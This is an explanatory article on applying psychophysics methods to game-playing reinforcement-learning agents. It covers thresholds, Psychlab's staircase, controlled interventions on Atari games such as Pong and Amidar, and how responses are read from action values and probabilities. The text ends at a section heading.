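# Psychophysics-style experiments on game-playing reinforcement-learning agents

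## What is a psychophysics experiment on a game-playing agent?

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how an observer's responses depend on the physical properties of a stimulus, such as its size, brightness or duration. The experimenter changes one property in controlled steps, holds the rest fixed, and records what the observer does. The observer is usually a person or an animal, but it can also be a deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that learns by trial and error to play a video game, usually from the screen's pixels.

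The Atari game Pong shows why such experiments are useful. Two paddles bat a ball across the screen, a player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports typical margins of 18 and 19 for two standard agents. Those are easy wins, but they don't show how the agent decides where to put its paddle. It could follow the ball, or it could line itself up with the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the ball. The second strategy could score about as well because the computer-controlled opponent also follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) measured a correlation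 above 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Only a change to the game can distinguish the two explanations, and when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, their agents fell to the level of random play.

### How the agent works

A game runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the current screen image), picks an action from a fixed list, and gets a reward, which in most games is the change in score. Pong has six actions, but they produce only three paddle motions (up, down and stay). The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's network so that the agent collects more reward over time.

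"Over time" needs a definition, and the usual one is the discounted return. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step $t$ as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored at once.

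The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. If the ball is heading for the bottom of the screen and the paddle is still too high, $Q$ for "down" should exceed $Q$ for "up". $V$ lies between them because it is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The agent's network learns only estimates of the true values, and these estimates can be wrong.

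Agents differ in which of these quantities the network puts out. DQN (short for deep Q-network), which dates from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), is a value-based agent: its only output is a list of action values. On the input side, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes, the program shrinks Atari's colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels to 110 × 84 in grey and crops it to 84 × 84. Heights therefore shrink by nearly half, and an object four pixels tall ends up about two pixels tall, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what the agent can detect. The network usually takes the last four frames together, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent then takes the action with the largest $Q$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, except when an exploration rule makes it pick at random. During training, each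 step moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$.

An actor-critic agent has two outputs. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability for each action, and the critic is an estimate of $V$. In A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced, one network normally produces both. Training makes an action more probable if the return that follows is better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it is worse. PPO, a later algorithm that many agents in this field use, has the same two outputs. An experimenter can therefore read a probability for each action from an actor-critic, but only one value for the whole situation, whereas a DQN gives a value for each action and no probabilities.

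### From stimulus level to threshold

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) analyses a human experiment that illustrates the method. In it, 59 participants each looked at 300 pairs of striped patches, one on each side of a central cross, and pressed a key to say which patch had the higher contrast. Each presentation and its response make up one trial. The contrast difference varied randomly from trial to trial. The researchers plotted how often participants chose the right-hand patch against this difference and got an S-shaped curve, called the psychometric function.

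Many experiments plot the proportion of correct answers instead. A general formula, which *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives in slightly different notation, is

$$\psi(x) = g + (1 - g - \lambda)\,F(x;\alpha,\beta).$$

Here $x$ is the stimulus level and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with $\alpha$ setting the position of the rise and $\beta$ its steepness. The guess rate $g$ is the proportion correct when the stimulus gives no useful information, which is 0.5 if there are two possible answers. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the proportion of errors that remain however easy the stimulus is. The threshold is the stimulus level at which $\psi$ reaches a criterion the experimenter chooses. With two possible answers, no lapses and a symmetric curve centred on $\alpha$, a criterion of 75% correct,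 halfway between guessing and perfect performance, puts the threshold at $\alpha$. With a lapse rate of 4%, $\psi$ is only 73% at $\alpha$, so the threshold is slightly higher than $\alpha$.

The criterion for a threshold varies between studies. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) uses a criterion of 75% for monkeys that judged the orientation of noisy patterns. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 50% for models that answered yes or no when asked whether they could detect a pattern. Two thresholds are comparable only if they have the same criterion and guess rate.

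The experimenter also has to choose which stimulus levels to test. The method of constant stimuli fixes a set of levels in advance and presents each one many times, while a staircase adjusts the level based on the responses so far. The simplest staircase makes the task harder after each success and easier after each failure, so it settles around the level where the agent succeeds half the time. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026) used this version to reach a threshold in fewer trials. However, trials near the threshold carry little information about lapses. When the trial-selection system in *ALINE* (2025) targeted guess and lapse rates, it chose stimuli at the extremes rather than near the threshold, because a mistake there is more likely to be a lapse than a failure to tell the stimuli apart.

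A psychophysics experiment takes more work than computing an average score, but it can reveal differences that the average hides. Suppose two agents do a two-choice task with objects of five sizes, all equally frequent, and both get 80% right. The first is perfect on the three largest sizes and guesses on the two smallest, so it has a size threshold. The second gets 80% right at every size, so its curve is flat and size is not what limits it. The average also depends on how often each size appears. If the experimenter shows each of the two small sizes twice as often, the first agent's average drops to 71%, although the agent and its threshold have not changed.

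Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) add in *Psychlab* that a threshold is practical because it is in the units of the stimulus. Someone who needs an agent to tell apart objects of a certain size can compare that size directly with the agent's threshold, but not with a mean reward of 0.8. Work on language models now uses the same reasoning. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) treats the model as an observer and fits its numerical responses across a controlled range of stimuli, because an aggregate score does not always show how responses vary with the input. The approach requires a property that comes in meaningful degrees, such as size or contrast. The visibility of Pong's opponent, at least in its plain form, is either on or off, so an experiment on it yields a difference between two conditions rather than a curve.

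### Psychlab and UNREAL

Ordinary games are poorly suited to measuring a threshold because success in them depends on several abilities at once. DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* illustrates this with a shopper who comes home without an item on the list. The shopper may have trouble searching the shelves, remembering the list, or doing both at once, and the missing item alone is not enough to determine which. Psychologists therefore test search and memory separately under controlled conditions. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind set out to do the same for agents.

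Psychlab is a virtual testing room inside DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game world. The agent stands on a platform in front of a large simulated monitor. It starts a trial by turning until a red cross in the middle of the monitor is at the centre of its view. Stimuli then appear, and the agent answers by turning to look at one of the targets, much as monkeys do in eye-tracking experiments. A correct trial earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Leibo and colleagues also tried penalties for wrong answers and small rewards for looking at the cross, but found that these made learning slower and less stable. Psychlab came with eight classic tasks, including visual search, acuity, memory for a growing list of pictures, and tracking several moving objects.

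Their experiments set the difficulty with an unusual staircase procedure. Each new trial is equally likely to be at the current level, one level harder, or at a level drawn at random from those reached so far. A score of 75% or better on the harder trials raises the level, and a score below 50% at the current level lowers it. Each episode lasts three minutes of game time and starts at the easiest level. The procedure feels like any other adaptive test to a person, but it also serves as a curriculum for an untrained network, because the network stays on the easiest level until it has learned it.

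People can take the same tests using a computer mouse, but their results are only loosely comparable with the agents'. The human data in the 2018 experiments come from a single expert observer, who also co-wrote the paper. Psychlab also measures reaction time in game steps, so human times depend on how fast the game runs, and Leibo and colleagues accept only qualitative comparisons of speed.

They tested UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built on A3C in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It receives a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels, plus its own last action and reward, and passes them through a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image) and then an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. It outputs a probability for each of 17 actions and an estimate of $V$.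 Unlike A3C, UNREAL also learns during training to control how much patches of the image change and to predict whether a reward is about to arrive, and it re-learns its value estimates from stored experience. The first two tasks serve only to shape what the network learns to detect in the image.

UNREAL's results were very strong for 2016. It averaged 87% of expert human performance on 13 levels of mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag, compared with 54% for plain A3C. On 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%, which suggests that a few extremely high scores raised the mean. Tests in Psychlab showed that its visual acuity was worse than the human observer's at the same 84 × 84 resolution, which could not have been inferred from those averages.

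### Training on the task, or testing a frozen agent

Psychlab's agents had to learn each laboratory task by reward, since they had no language in which to receive instructions. Leibo and colleagues compare this to work with monkeys, which also learn the task through reward, often over months, where a human volunteer needs about an hour. (Newer systems can skip the step. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gave 30 tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 100 people and three vision-language agents through the same browser pages, with written instructions for both.)

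This type of experiment measures what a given network and training method can learn to discriminate, and at what threshold. A low threshold is solid evidence that the relevant information gets through the network. A failure is harder to interpret. For example, UNREAL stayed at chance when reporting which way a cloud of dots was drifting, but macaques learn that task through a sequence of easier ones, and Leibo and colleagues think a similar sequence might have worked for the agent. Long training on one discrimination can also improve performance on it, so the measured threshold may partly reflect the experiment's own training.

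The other design starts with an agent that has already learned an ordinary game. The experimenter freezes its weights, changes the game, and watches what the policy does. Blüml and colleagues did this with Atari agents, most of them downloaded from public collections. They altered the games by overwriting values in memory, and ran 30 episodes of each altered version. In a version of Pong where the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, a DQN's typical margin fell from 19 to −15.

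Such a drop shows that the policy depended on something the change disturbed, but it does not show what. A motionless opponent also produces combinations of ball and paddle positions that never came up in training, and a network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input. Blüml and colleagues had people play altered games too, and most scored as well as before or better. It is therefore unlikely that the games had simply become harder, but unfamiliar input could still explain the drop.

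Some experiments combine the two designs. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to sort intervals relative to two anchor durations, then tests them on durations in between. This yields a psychometric function over stimuli that earned no reward in training. The paper also shows that a laboratory task can fail to reveal whether an agent has learned to time intervals. In another of its tasks, the agent must wait for soup to cook, and an agent that interacts with the oven continuously gets its soup as reliably as one that has learned how long to wait.

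For Pong, the experiment's design determines what the experimenter can learn. A laboratory version could reward an agent for reporting the height of a dot on a monitor, then shrink the dot step by step to find the smallest ball that the network can learn to locate. The agent that wins at ordinary Pong might pass that test easily and still steer by the opponent's paddle. To find out whether it does, the experimenter has to keep that agent's weights fixed and break the correlation between the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball.

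## How can one thing in a game be changed while the rest stays fixed?

An experimenter can test whether a Pong agent steers by the ball or by the opponent's paddle by moving one and leaving the other in place. This takes some care because the game's program makes almost everything on the screen interdependent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, the ball bounces off the paddles, and the score depends on both. The experimenter has to override one of these dependencies at a chosen moment without disturbing the others.

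### Designing the change

The work starts with a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Many claims about game-playing agents do not meet this standard. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of a result that would refute this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects matter, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. For Pong, the hypothesis could be that the agent has learned to use the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's, and therefore moves its own paddle to that height. If so, moving the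 opponent's paddle while leaving the ball in place should shift the agent's paddle too.

The experimenter picks the variable that the hypothesis is about, here the vertical position of the opponent's paddle, and chooses its levels, say displacements of −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30 pixels. The experimenter then fixes the random seed, lets a frozen agent play up to a chosen moment, and saves the complete state of the game and the agent. Five copies of the game, or branches, start from that state, each with a different displacement. The agent plays on in every branch, and the experimenter compares its actions with those in the zero-displacement branch. That branch should go through the same saving, editing and restarting as the others, so that any side effect of the procedure shows up there too. The experiment needs repeating from many saved states, since the agent may, for example, rely on the opponent's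 paddle only when the ball is far away.

Everything else stays fixed only at the moment of the change. Once the agent acts differently in one branch, the ball takes a different path, the opponent responds to it, and soon the two games have little in common. These later differences still result from the change, but many other things also contribute to them. The agent's first few actions are therefore much easier to interpret than its final score.

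*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes states that an agent visits under its own policy, states that it could reach but normally doesn't, and states that no sequence of actions can produce. An experimenter can easily start an agent in a reachable but unusual state by making it take 10 or 20 random actions, or by having it take over a game that a person began. However, such a state differs from the familiar ones in many ways, so if the agent then plays badly, the experimenter can't tell which difference caused it. Editing a single component of the game avoids this problem, but often creates a state that could never have come up in training.

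### Seeds and branches

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from DeepMind, give a formal version of this procedure. They write the game and the agent as four functions:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

At step $t$, the game's state $w_t$ depends on its previous state and the agent's last action, and it produces the observation $o_t$. The agent combines this observation with its previous internal state to get $m_t$, then chooses the action $a_t$. All the randomness comes from the seed $\omega$, so fixing $\omega$ determines the whole game, and the experimenter can rewind it to any step and get exactly the same continuation. Changing $\omega$ at the start gives a new game. Changing the state at step $t$ while keeping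 $\omega$ gives a branch with the same past as the original game before step $t$.

The branch has to include $m_t$. For an agent with an LSTM, $m_t$ is the network's memory of the game so far, and for a standard DQN it is little more than the last few frames. An experimenter who copies the game but restarts the agent's memory changes that memory as well as the thing they meant to change.

Sharing a seed also makes the comparison more precise. If $X$ is the readout in the altered branch and $Y$ the readout in the unaltered one, the variance of their difference is

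$$\mathrm{var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{var}(X) + \mathrm{var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(X, Y).$$

Suppose the two readouts each have a variance of 1. With independent seeds, their covariance is 0 and their difference has a variance of 2. If sharing a seed gives them a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to 0.2, and a tenth as many pairs of rollouts give the same precision.

Giving the branches the same seed often fails to keep their random events matched. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for epidemic simulations in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, but it applies equally to games. Most such programs take all their random numbers from a single stream. Suppose each enemy in a maze game turns in a random direction at each junction, and an experimenter removes the first enemy. The second enemy now gets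 the number that would have gone to the first, the third gets the second's, and soon every enemy is in a different place from where it would have been. The agent's score may then change a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing enemy.

Klein and colleagues solve this by giving every type of decision its own stream of random numbers, moving each stream to a set position at every time step, and giving each individual a fixed place in the list of draws. The second enemy would then make the same random choices whether or not the first one existed. In some of their applications, the method cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. An agent that samples its actions from a policy also uses random draws, so it needs the same treatment.

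### Why watching is not enough

For Pong, let $X$ be the height of the ball, $Y$ the height of the opponent's paddle, and $Z$ the height to which the agent then moves its own paddle. In ordinary play,

$$X = f_X(U_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = f_Z(X, Y, U_Z),$$

where the $U$ terms stand for all other influences. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(Y = y)$, replaces the middle equation with $Y = y$ and leaves the other two alone. The opponent's paddle then no longer depends on the ball, but the agent still responds to both as before. The probability $P(Z \mid Y = y)$ describes what the agent does when the paddle happens to be at height $y$, which nearly always means that the ball is there too. $P(Z \mid \mathrm{do}(Y = y))$ describes what it does when the experimenter puts the paddle there, wherever the ball may be.

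Watching an agent play and intervening in its game can give very different results. In one of the small grid worlds that Déletang and colleagues built, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens it. One agent always fetches the key if the door is closed, but only about half the time if it is open. In ordinary play, it gets the reward 97% of the time with the key and 99% without it, so the key looks useless. When the experimenters decided whether the agent got the key, the figures were 98% with it and 50% without. Ordinary play didn't show the key's effect because the agent went without the key only when the door was open.

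A second example is a memory task in which a tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which way to turn at the end. The agent can see only one tile around itself. Two agents solved this task almost perfectly, although one had no memory component. When the experimenters pushed the agents to the opposite wall partway along, the agent with a memory still ended up on the correct side in over 99% of cases. The agent without one did so in 11% of cases for one type of tile and 0.4% for the other. It had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position to choose the turn.

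More data from ordinary play would not have helped in either case. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are so closely correlated that even a million games contain very few moments when the two hypotheses predict different actions. Déletang and colleagues also use an example with two figures, one red and one blue, that step left or right at the same moment. One copies the other, except for a random move 10% of the time. Watching them gives no information about which one leads, so the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5. If the experimenter pushes red to the left and blue still goes right, that probability rises to 0.82.

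Observation is still useful for discarding weak hypotheses with little effort. Atrey and colleagues suspected that enemies in the maze game Amidar became more salient near the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, they found little relation between distance and saliency, which made a causal link unlikely. They then moved the enemies closer and farther away, which had almost no effect on saliency.

### Painting pixels and editing memory

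Editing the image before it reaches the network requires the least access to the game. An experimenter can recolour an object, blur it, or cover it with the background colour, and this works for any game. But the edit doesn't change the game's own state, so a ball the experimenter paints out still bounces, and one the experimenter paints in passes through the paddle. The program also draws each frame from that unchanged state, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit on every frame.

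Pixel edits can also produce images that no state of the game could generate. Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's learned function may not be well defined for such images. If a grey patch covers the ball, the network may respond to the patch as a new object or to the ball's absence. Even recolouring one object can change others. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) note in *OCAtari* that the opponent's paddle in Pong has the same colour as the scores, so a program that replaces this colour everywhere also changes the scoreboard. Causal researchers call this a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally changes other relevant things along with its target.

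Frame stacks cause a subtler problem, which isn't limited to pixel edits. An Atari agent usually gets its information about motion from the last four frames. If the experimenter moves the ball across the screen just before the latest frame, the ball is on the left in three frames and on the right in the fourth. The stack then implies a speed that never occurs in the game, and the agent may respond to this speed instead of the new position. The experimenter can avoid this by making the change before play begins, as Witty and colleagues did with all their edits to the game, or by redrawing the older frames with the same change. The problem lasts longer in agents with an LSTM, whose memory may contain traces of the old position well after the old frames are gone. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on these agents.

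Editing the game's memory changes how the game plays, because the program uses the new value to compute collisions, scores and later frames. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, but the games' source code is not available, so researchers have to find out what each byte does. For OCAtari, Delfosse and colleagues had people and agents play while a vision program tracked the objects by colour. They then looked for bytes whose values correlated with the objects' positions. They could also change one byte at a time and see what happened on the screen.

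*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a set of altered Atari games, uses this kind of map to make its changes. In Freeway, where the player crosses ten lanes of traffic, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Some changes need a rule instead of a single value. To make Pong's opponent stand still after it returns the ball, HackAtari compares the ball's position at successive steps to tell which way it is moving. While the ball travels toward the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent to the position it had when it hit the ball.

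Editing the game's memory suits agents that have already learned the original game, since everything else in the game stays the same. The main limit of this method is that it can only change what is stored in memory. The ladders in the platform game Kangaroo are not stored there, so no memory edit can move them. Some bytes also encode several properties, such as an object's type and orientation, so writing to such a byte can change both.

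### Rewriting the game

An experimenter who has a game's source code can vary nearly anything in it. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar for this reason, and the same research group then built Toybox, which Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) introduced in *TOYBOX*. A longer paper with the same main title, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), covers Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Each game keeps its data in two structures, one for settings that normally stay the same for a whole game, such as the rules for enemy movement, and one for whatever can change from frame to frame. The experimenter can pause the game at any point, export the state as text, edit it, and resume play from the edited version.

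However, Toybox's games are not exact copies of the Atari originals. Tosch and colleagues did not have the source code, so they aimed for versions in which trained agents perform about as well as in the originals. To check this, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and compared their scores on the Atari and Toybox versions. Space Invaders was a poor match because Toybox includes only the game's first level.

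Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, have since rewritten more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. An experimenter can change a rule before the game starts or adjust the state after each step, for instance to relocate an object. Kangaroo's ladders can now move, too. The random key is part of the game state, so a copy of the state includes it. However, JAXtari does not reproduce the original games bit for bit, and Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues point out that small differences between simulators are enough to prevent a policy trained in one from transferring directly to another. In practice, an experiment on a rewritten game needs agents trained on that version. This training is now fairly quick, taking less than an hour on a single processor for 100 million steps from pixels.

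Psychlab shows images on a virtual monitor instead of using a game. Its script sets each image's position and size and uses timers to remove the images, so the experimenter can control how long a stimulus stays visible and show combinations that no arcade game would produce. When the agent turns to look somewhere, its entire view shifts, so the same image can land on different parts of the network's input. To prevent this, each trial starts with the agent looking at a central cross.

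Even in a laboratory, two things can change together by accident. In the version that Leibo and colleagues used for their experiments, the game window grew with its resolution. The human observer saw a much larger picture at 640 × 640 pixels than at 84 × 84, so the two conditions differed in size as well as sharpness. The public release lets experimenters set window size and resolution separately.

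### How a change can fail in Amidar

In Amidar, the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid that five enemies patrol. To test whether an agent has learned to avoid enemies, an experimenter can place one right around the corner from the player and see whether the agent turns away. This experiment fails with the game's usual enemies, without producing an error message.

Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that the enemies move in fixed loops, probably read from a lookup table. Toybox's default version uses such a table to find each enemy's position from the current time, without using its previous position. If an experimenter moves an enemy, the enemy therefore jumps back to its programmed path at the next update. The agent behaves much as usual, and an experimenter who looks only at the scores could conclude that it ignores enemies, even though it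 had almost nothing to respond to.

The HackAtari paper reports a similar problem in Pong, which stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, bytes 21 and 50. Writing to byte 21 works, but the game overwrites any change to byte 50 at the next step.

The experimenter can easily detect both failures by letting the game run for a few steps after the change, reading the state again, and checking that the object is where it should be. Every such experiment should include this check, which matters most when the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

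Tosch and colleagues replaced the table with rules that compute each enemy's next position from its current one, so that moved enemies stay moved. One rule makes the enemies bounce diagonally around the board, which is how players believe the original enemies move. Another makes them turn at random at each junction, and a third makes them wander until they see the player and then chase the player. But a new movement rule is a second change, since the agent had trained only with the table. Tosch and colleagues therefore also ran each rule with the enemies in their normal starting places, and measured the effect of moving them as the difference from that baseline. Witty and colleagues made a smaller change that needs no new rule. They shifted one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its usual path, so it followed the same route but reached each point at a different time.

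### Choosing the levels

A fixed grid is the easiest design to interpret. Tosch and colleagues tested whether a Breakout agent can return a ball from any direction by varying the ball's launch angle in steps of 5°, which gives 72 levels. In an earlier paper, Foley and colleagues ran 30 trials per angle, each with one life and a four-minute limit. That makes 2,160 games for one agent, yet the precision at each angle is still modest. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its success rate is 9 percentage points after 30 trials. It would be under 2 points after 1,000, the number of rollouts Déletang and colleagues used for most of their estimates.

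A grid can also include levels at which the task is impossible, and these should not count against the agent. In Breakout, for example, a ball launched exactly horizontally bounces between the side walls forever because the game has no gravity, so every agent scores zero.

Random sampling covers a wide range of situations with fewer trials for each. Besides shifting enemies, Witty and colleagues removed between one and four of them, filled in one to four segments, or started the player on a random free tile with at least one tile between it and any enemy. The results average over many levels of a change, so they can show that a kind of change matters but not how much of it is needed. Recording the level used in each trial makes it possible to draw a rough curve afterwards.

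The altered game may also offer less reward or be harder to learn. To check, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each type of change. Agents trained with random starting positions earned 90% as much as the standard agent did in the normal game, whereas those trained with some enemies missing earned only 14%. A low score with missing enemies is therefore weak evidence that the standard agent generalises badly, because even agents trained on that version scored poorly.

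### The adaptive staircase

Psychlab's staircase, by contrast, chooses levels during the test. When the current level is $c$, each trial is equally likely to be a base trial at level $c$, an advance trial at level $c + 1$, or a probe trial at a random level from 1 to $c$. The staircase applies its 75% criterion for moving up after $c$ advance trials, and its 50% criterion for moving down after $c$ base trials. Moving up therefore takes more evidence as the task gets harder. At level 1, one correct advance trial is enough, while at level 4 the agent needs three out of four.

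This spreads the trials more widely than an ordinary staircase, which stays close to the threshold. If $c$ is 6 and the probe levels are equally likely, about 39% of trials are at level 6, 33% at level 7, and between 5% and 6% at each of the five easier levels. The easy trials let the experimenter draw the whole psychometric function and notice lapses. In tests that vary two properties, such as the size and contrast of a shape, the staircase keeps a separate level for each property, and an advance trial makes only one of them harder.

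The staircase matters as a curriculum because an untrained network responds at random. If the stimuli were tiny and faint from the start, its occasional rewards would carry very little information about what to look for. A lucky guess can raise the level early on, but an untrained agent completes few trials before the episode ends and the level resets. Leibo and colleagues add that the probe trials continue to include easier levels, so the network doesn't forget what it learned there while it practises harder ones.

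The drawback is that the staircase now trains the agent as well as measuring it. Two networks that improve at different speeds get different training, and one that never gets past level 5 has had hardly any practice beyond level 6. Its poor results with the smallest stimuli could reflect a limit of its vision or just a lack of experience with them. A frozen agent doesn't have this problem, because nothing it sees during the test can change its weights.

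## How is the response read from the agent's actions and value estimates?

Moving the ball in front of a frozen Pong agent can change the action it takes, the probabilities of its other actions, its value estimate, and the course of the rest of the game. Any of these can serve as the readout, the quantity the experimenter treats as the response. They don't always agree, so the experimenter should pick one before seeing the results. The table gives the usual choices, where $s$ is the original situation, $\tilde{s}$ is the same situation after the change, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$.

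| Readout | Formula | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, or a draw from $\pi(a \mid s)$ | any agent |
| Change in action probability | $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(a \mid s)$ | actor-critic |
| Log-odds of $a$ over $b$ | $\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(b \mid s)$ | actor-critic |
| Divergence between action distributions | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})}$ | actor-critic |
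| Action gap | $Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$, where $a_1$ is the best action and $a_2$ the second-best | DQN |
| Change in value | $V(\tilde{s}) - V(s)$ | actor-critic; for a DQN, $V$ is the largest $Q$ |
| Response time | smallest $j$ for which $\tilde{a}_{t+j} \neq a_{t+j}$ | any agent |
| Outcome of a rollout | $\hat{p} = m/n$, for an event that occurs in $m$ of $n$ rollouts | any agent |

### Choices and action values

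An agent's choice can reverse while its highest action value barely changes. In an invented example, a DQN agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. Its action values for left, stay and right are 1.20, 1.10 and 1.25, so it moves right. The experimenter shifts the ball a little, and the values become 1.30, 1.10 and 1.22. The agent now moves left, but its highest value has risen by just 0.05. A plot of that value against ball position would show only a small change where the agent switches direction.

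If the experimenter instead brightens the background and this adds 0.5 to each of the original values, the best value rises to 1.75. This increase is ten times as large as the previous one, but the agent still moves right. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that only the order of the action values matters for the choice, so applying any strictly increasing function to all of them leaves the best action the same.

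The difference $Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right})$ is a better measure in both cases. It goes from −0.05 to 0.08 when the ball moves, and it stays at −0.05 when the background brightens. The action gap is less informative because it is never negative. When the ball moves, it goes from 0.05 to 0.08, which looks like a slightly stronger preference even though the preferred action has switched from right to left. The gap is useful for judging how close an agent is to switching, as long as the experimenter also records which action has the higher value.

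In trained agents, the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions can be tiny. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 in the submarine game Seaquest, where the average value was about 15. A 1% change in value is nearly four times that gap, so it could easily reverse the choice if it affected one action more than another, but not if it affected all of them equally. Small errors in the network can also reorder the actions, so a single reversal is weak evidence that the agent treats the two situations as importantly different. It may not matter much whether the submarine turns now or one step later. To find situations where the choice does matter, *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) searched for those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest $Q$.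 In the diving game Name This Game, the search found a moment near the pipe that refills the player's air.

### Action probabilities

The actor in an actor-critic agent computes a score $z_a$ for each action, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

The log-odds of one action over another are the difference between their logits, $z_a - z_b$. Probabilities are easier to interpret, but the same change in log-odds moves them less when they are near 0 or 1. With two actions, raising the log-odds by 1 takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. Log-odds are therefore better for detecting a shift in something the agent nearly always does. But they can also make a trivial shift look large. An action that goes from one chance in a million to one in 100,000 gains 2.3 in log-odds, though the agent will still almost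 never take it.

An experimenter can compute action probabilities for a DQN by applying a softmax to $Q(s,a)/\tau$, but has to choose the temperature $\tau$. In the invented example, moving the ball cuts the probability of "right" from 55% to 28% if $\tau$ is 0.1, but only from 36% to 34% if $\tau$ is 1, so the apparent size of the effect depends mostly on the experimenter's choice of $\tau$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the table summarises the change across all the actions. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but it doesn't show which actions became more likely. If a Pong agent's probabilities for up, stay and down start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, a change to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.12. A change to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives the same value, although it makes down more likely instead of up. The divergence can also exceed 1 while the paddle moves as before,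 if the policy shifts 70% of its probability from one of Pong's actions for "up" to another. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before calculating the divergence prevents this.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used the same measure on networks that predict the next frames of a game, not on an agent's policy. Zhang shifted one network's internal activity along directions that encode object positions in Breakout and measured how far its predictions diverged from the originals. Larger shifts gave larger divergences, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is not very surprising, since pushing a network harder in almost any direction should disturb its output more. A shift along the paddle direction also had about 16 times the effect of an equal shift along the ball direction, which is more informative because the size of the shift can't explain the difference.

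### What goes into a value estimate

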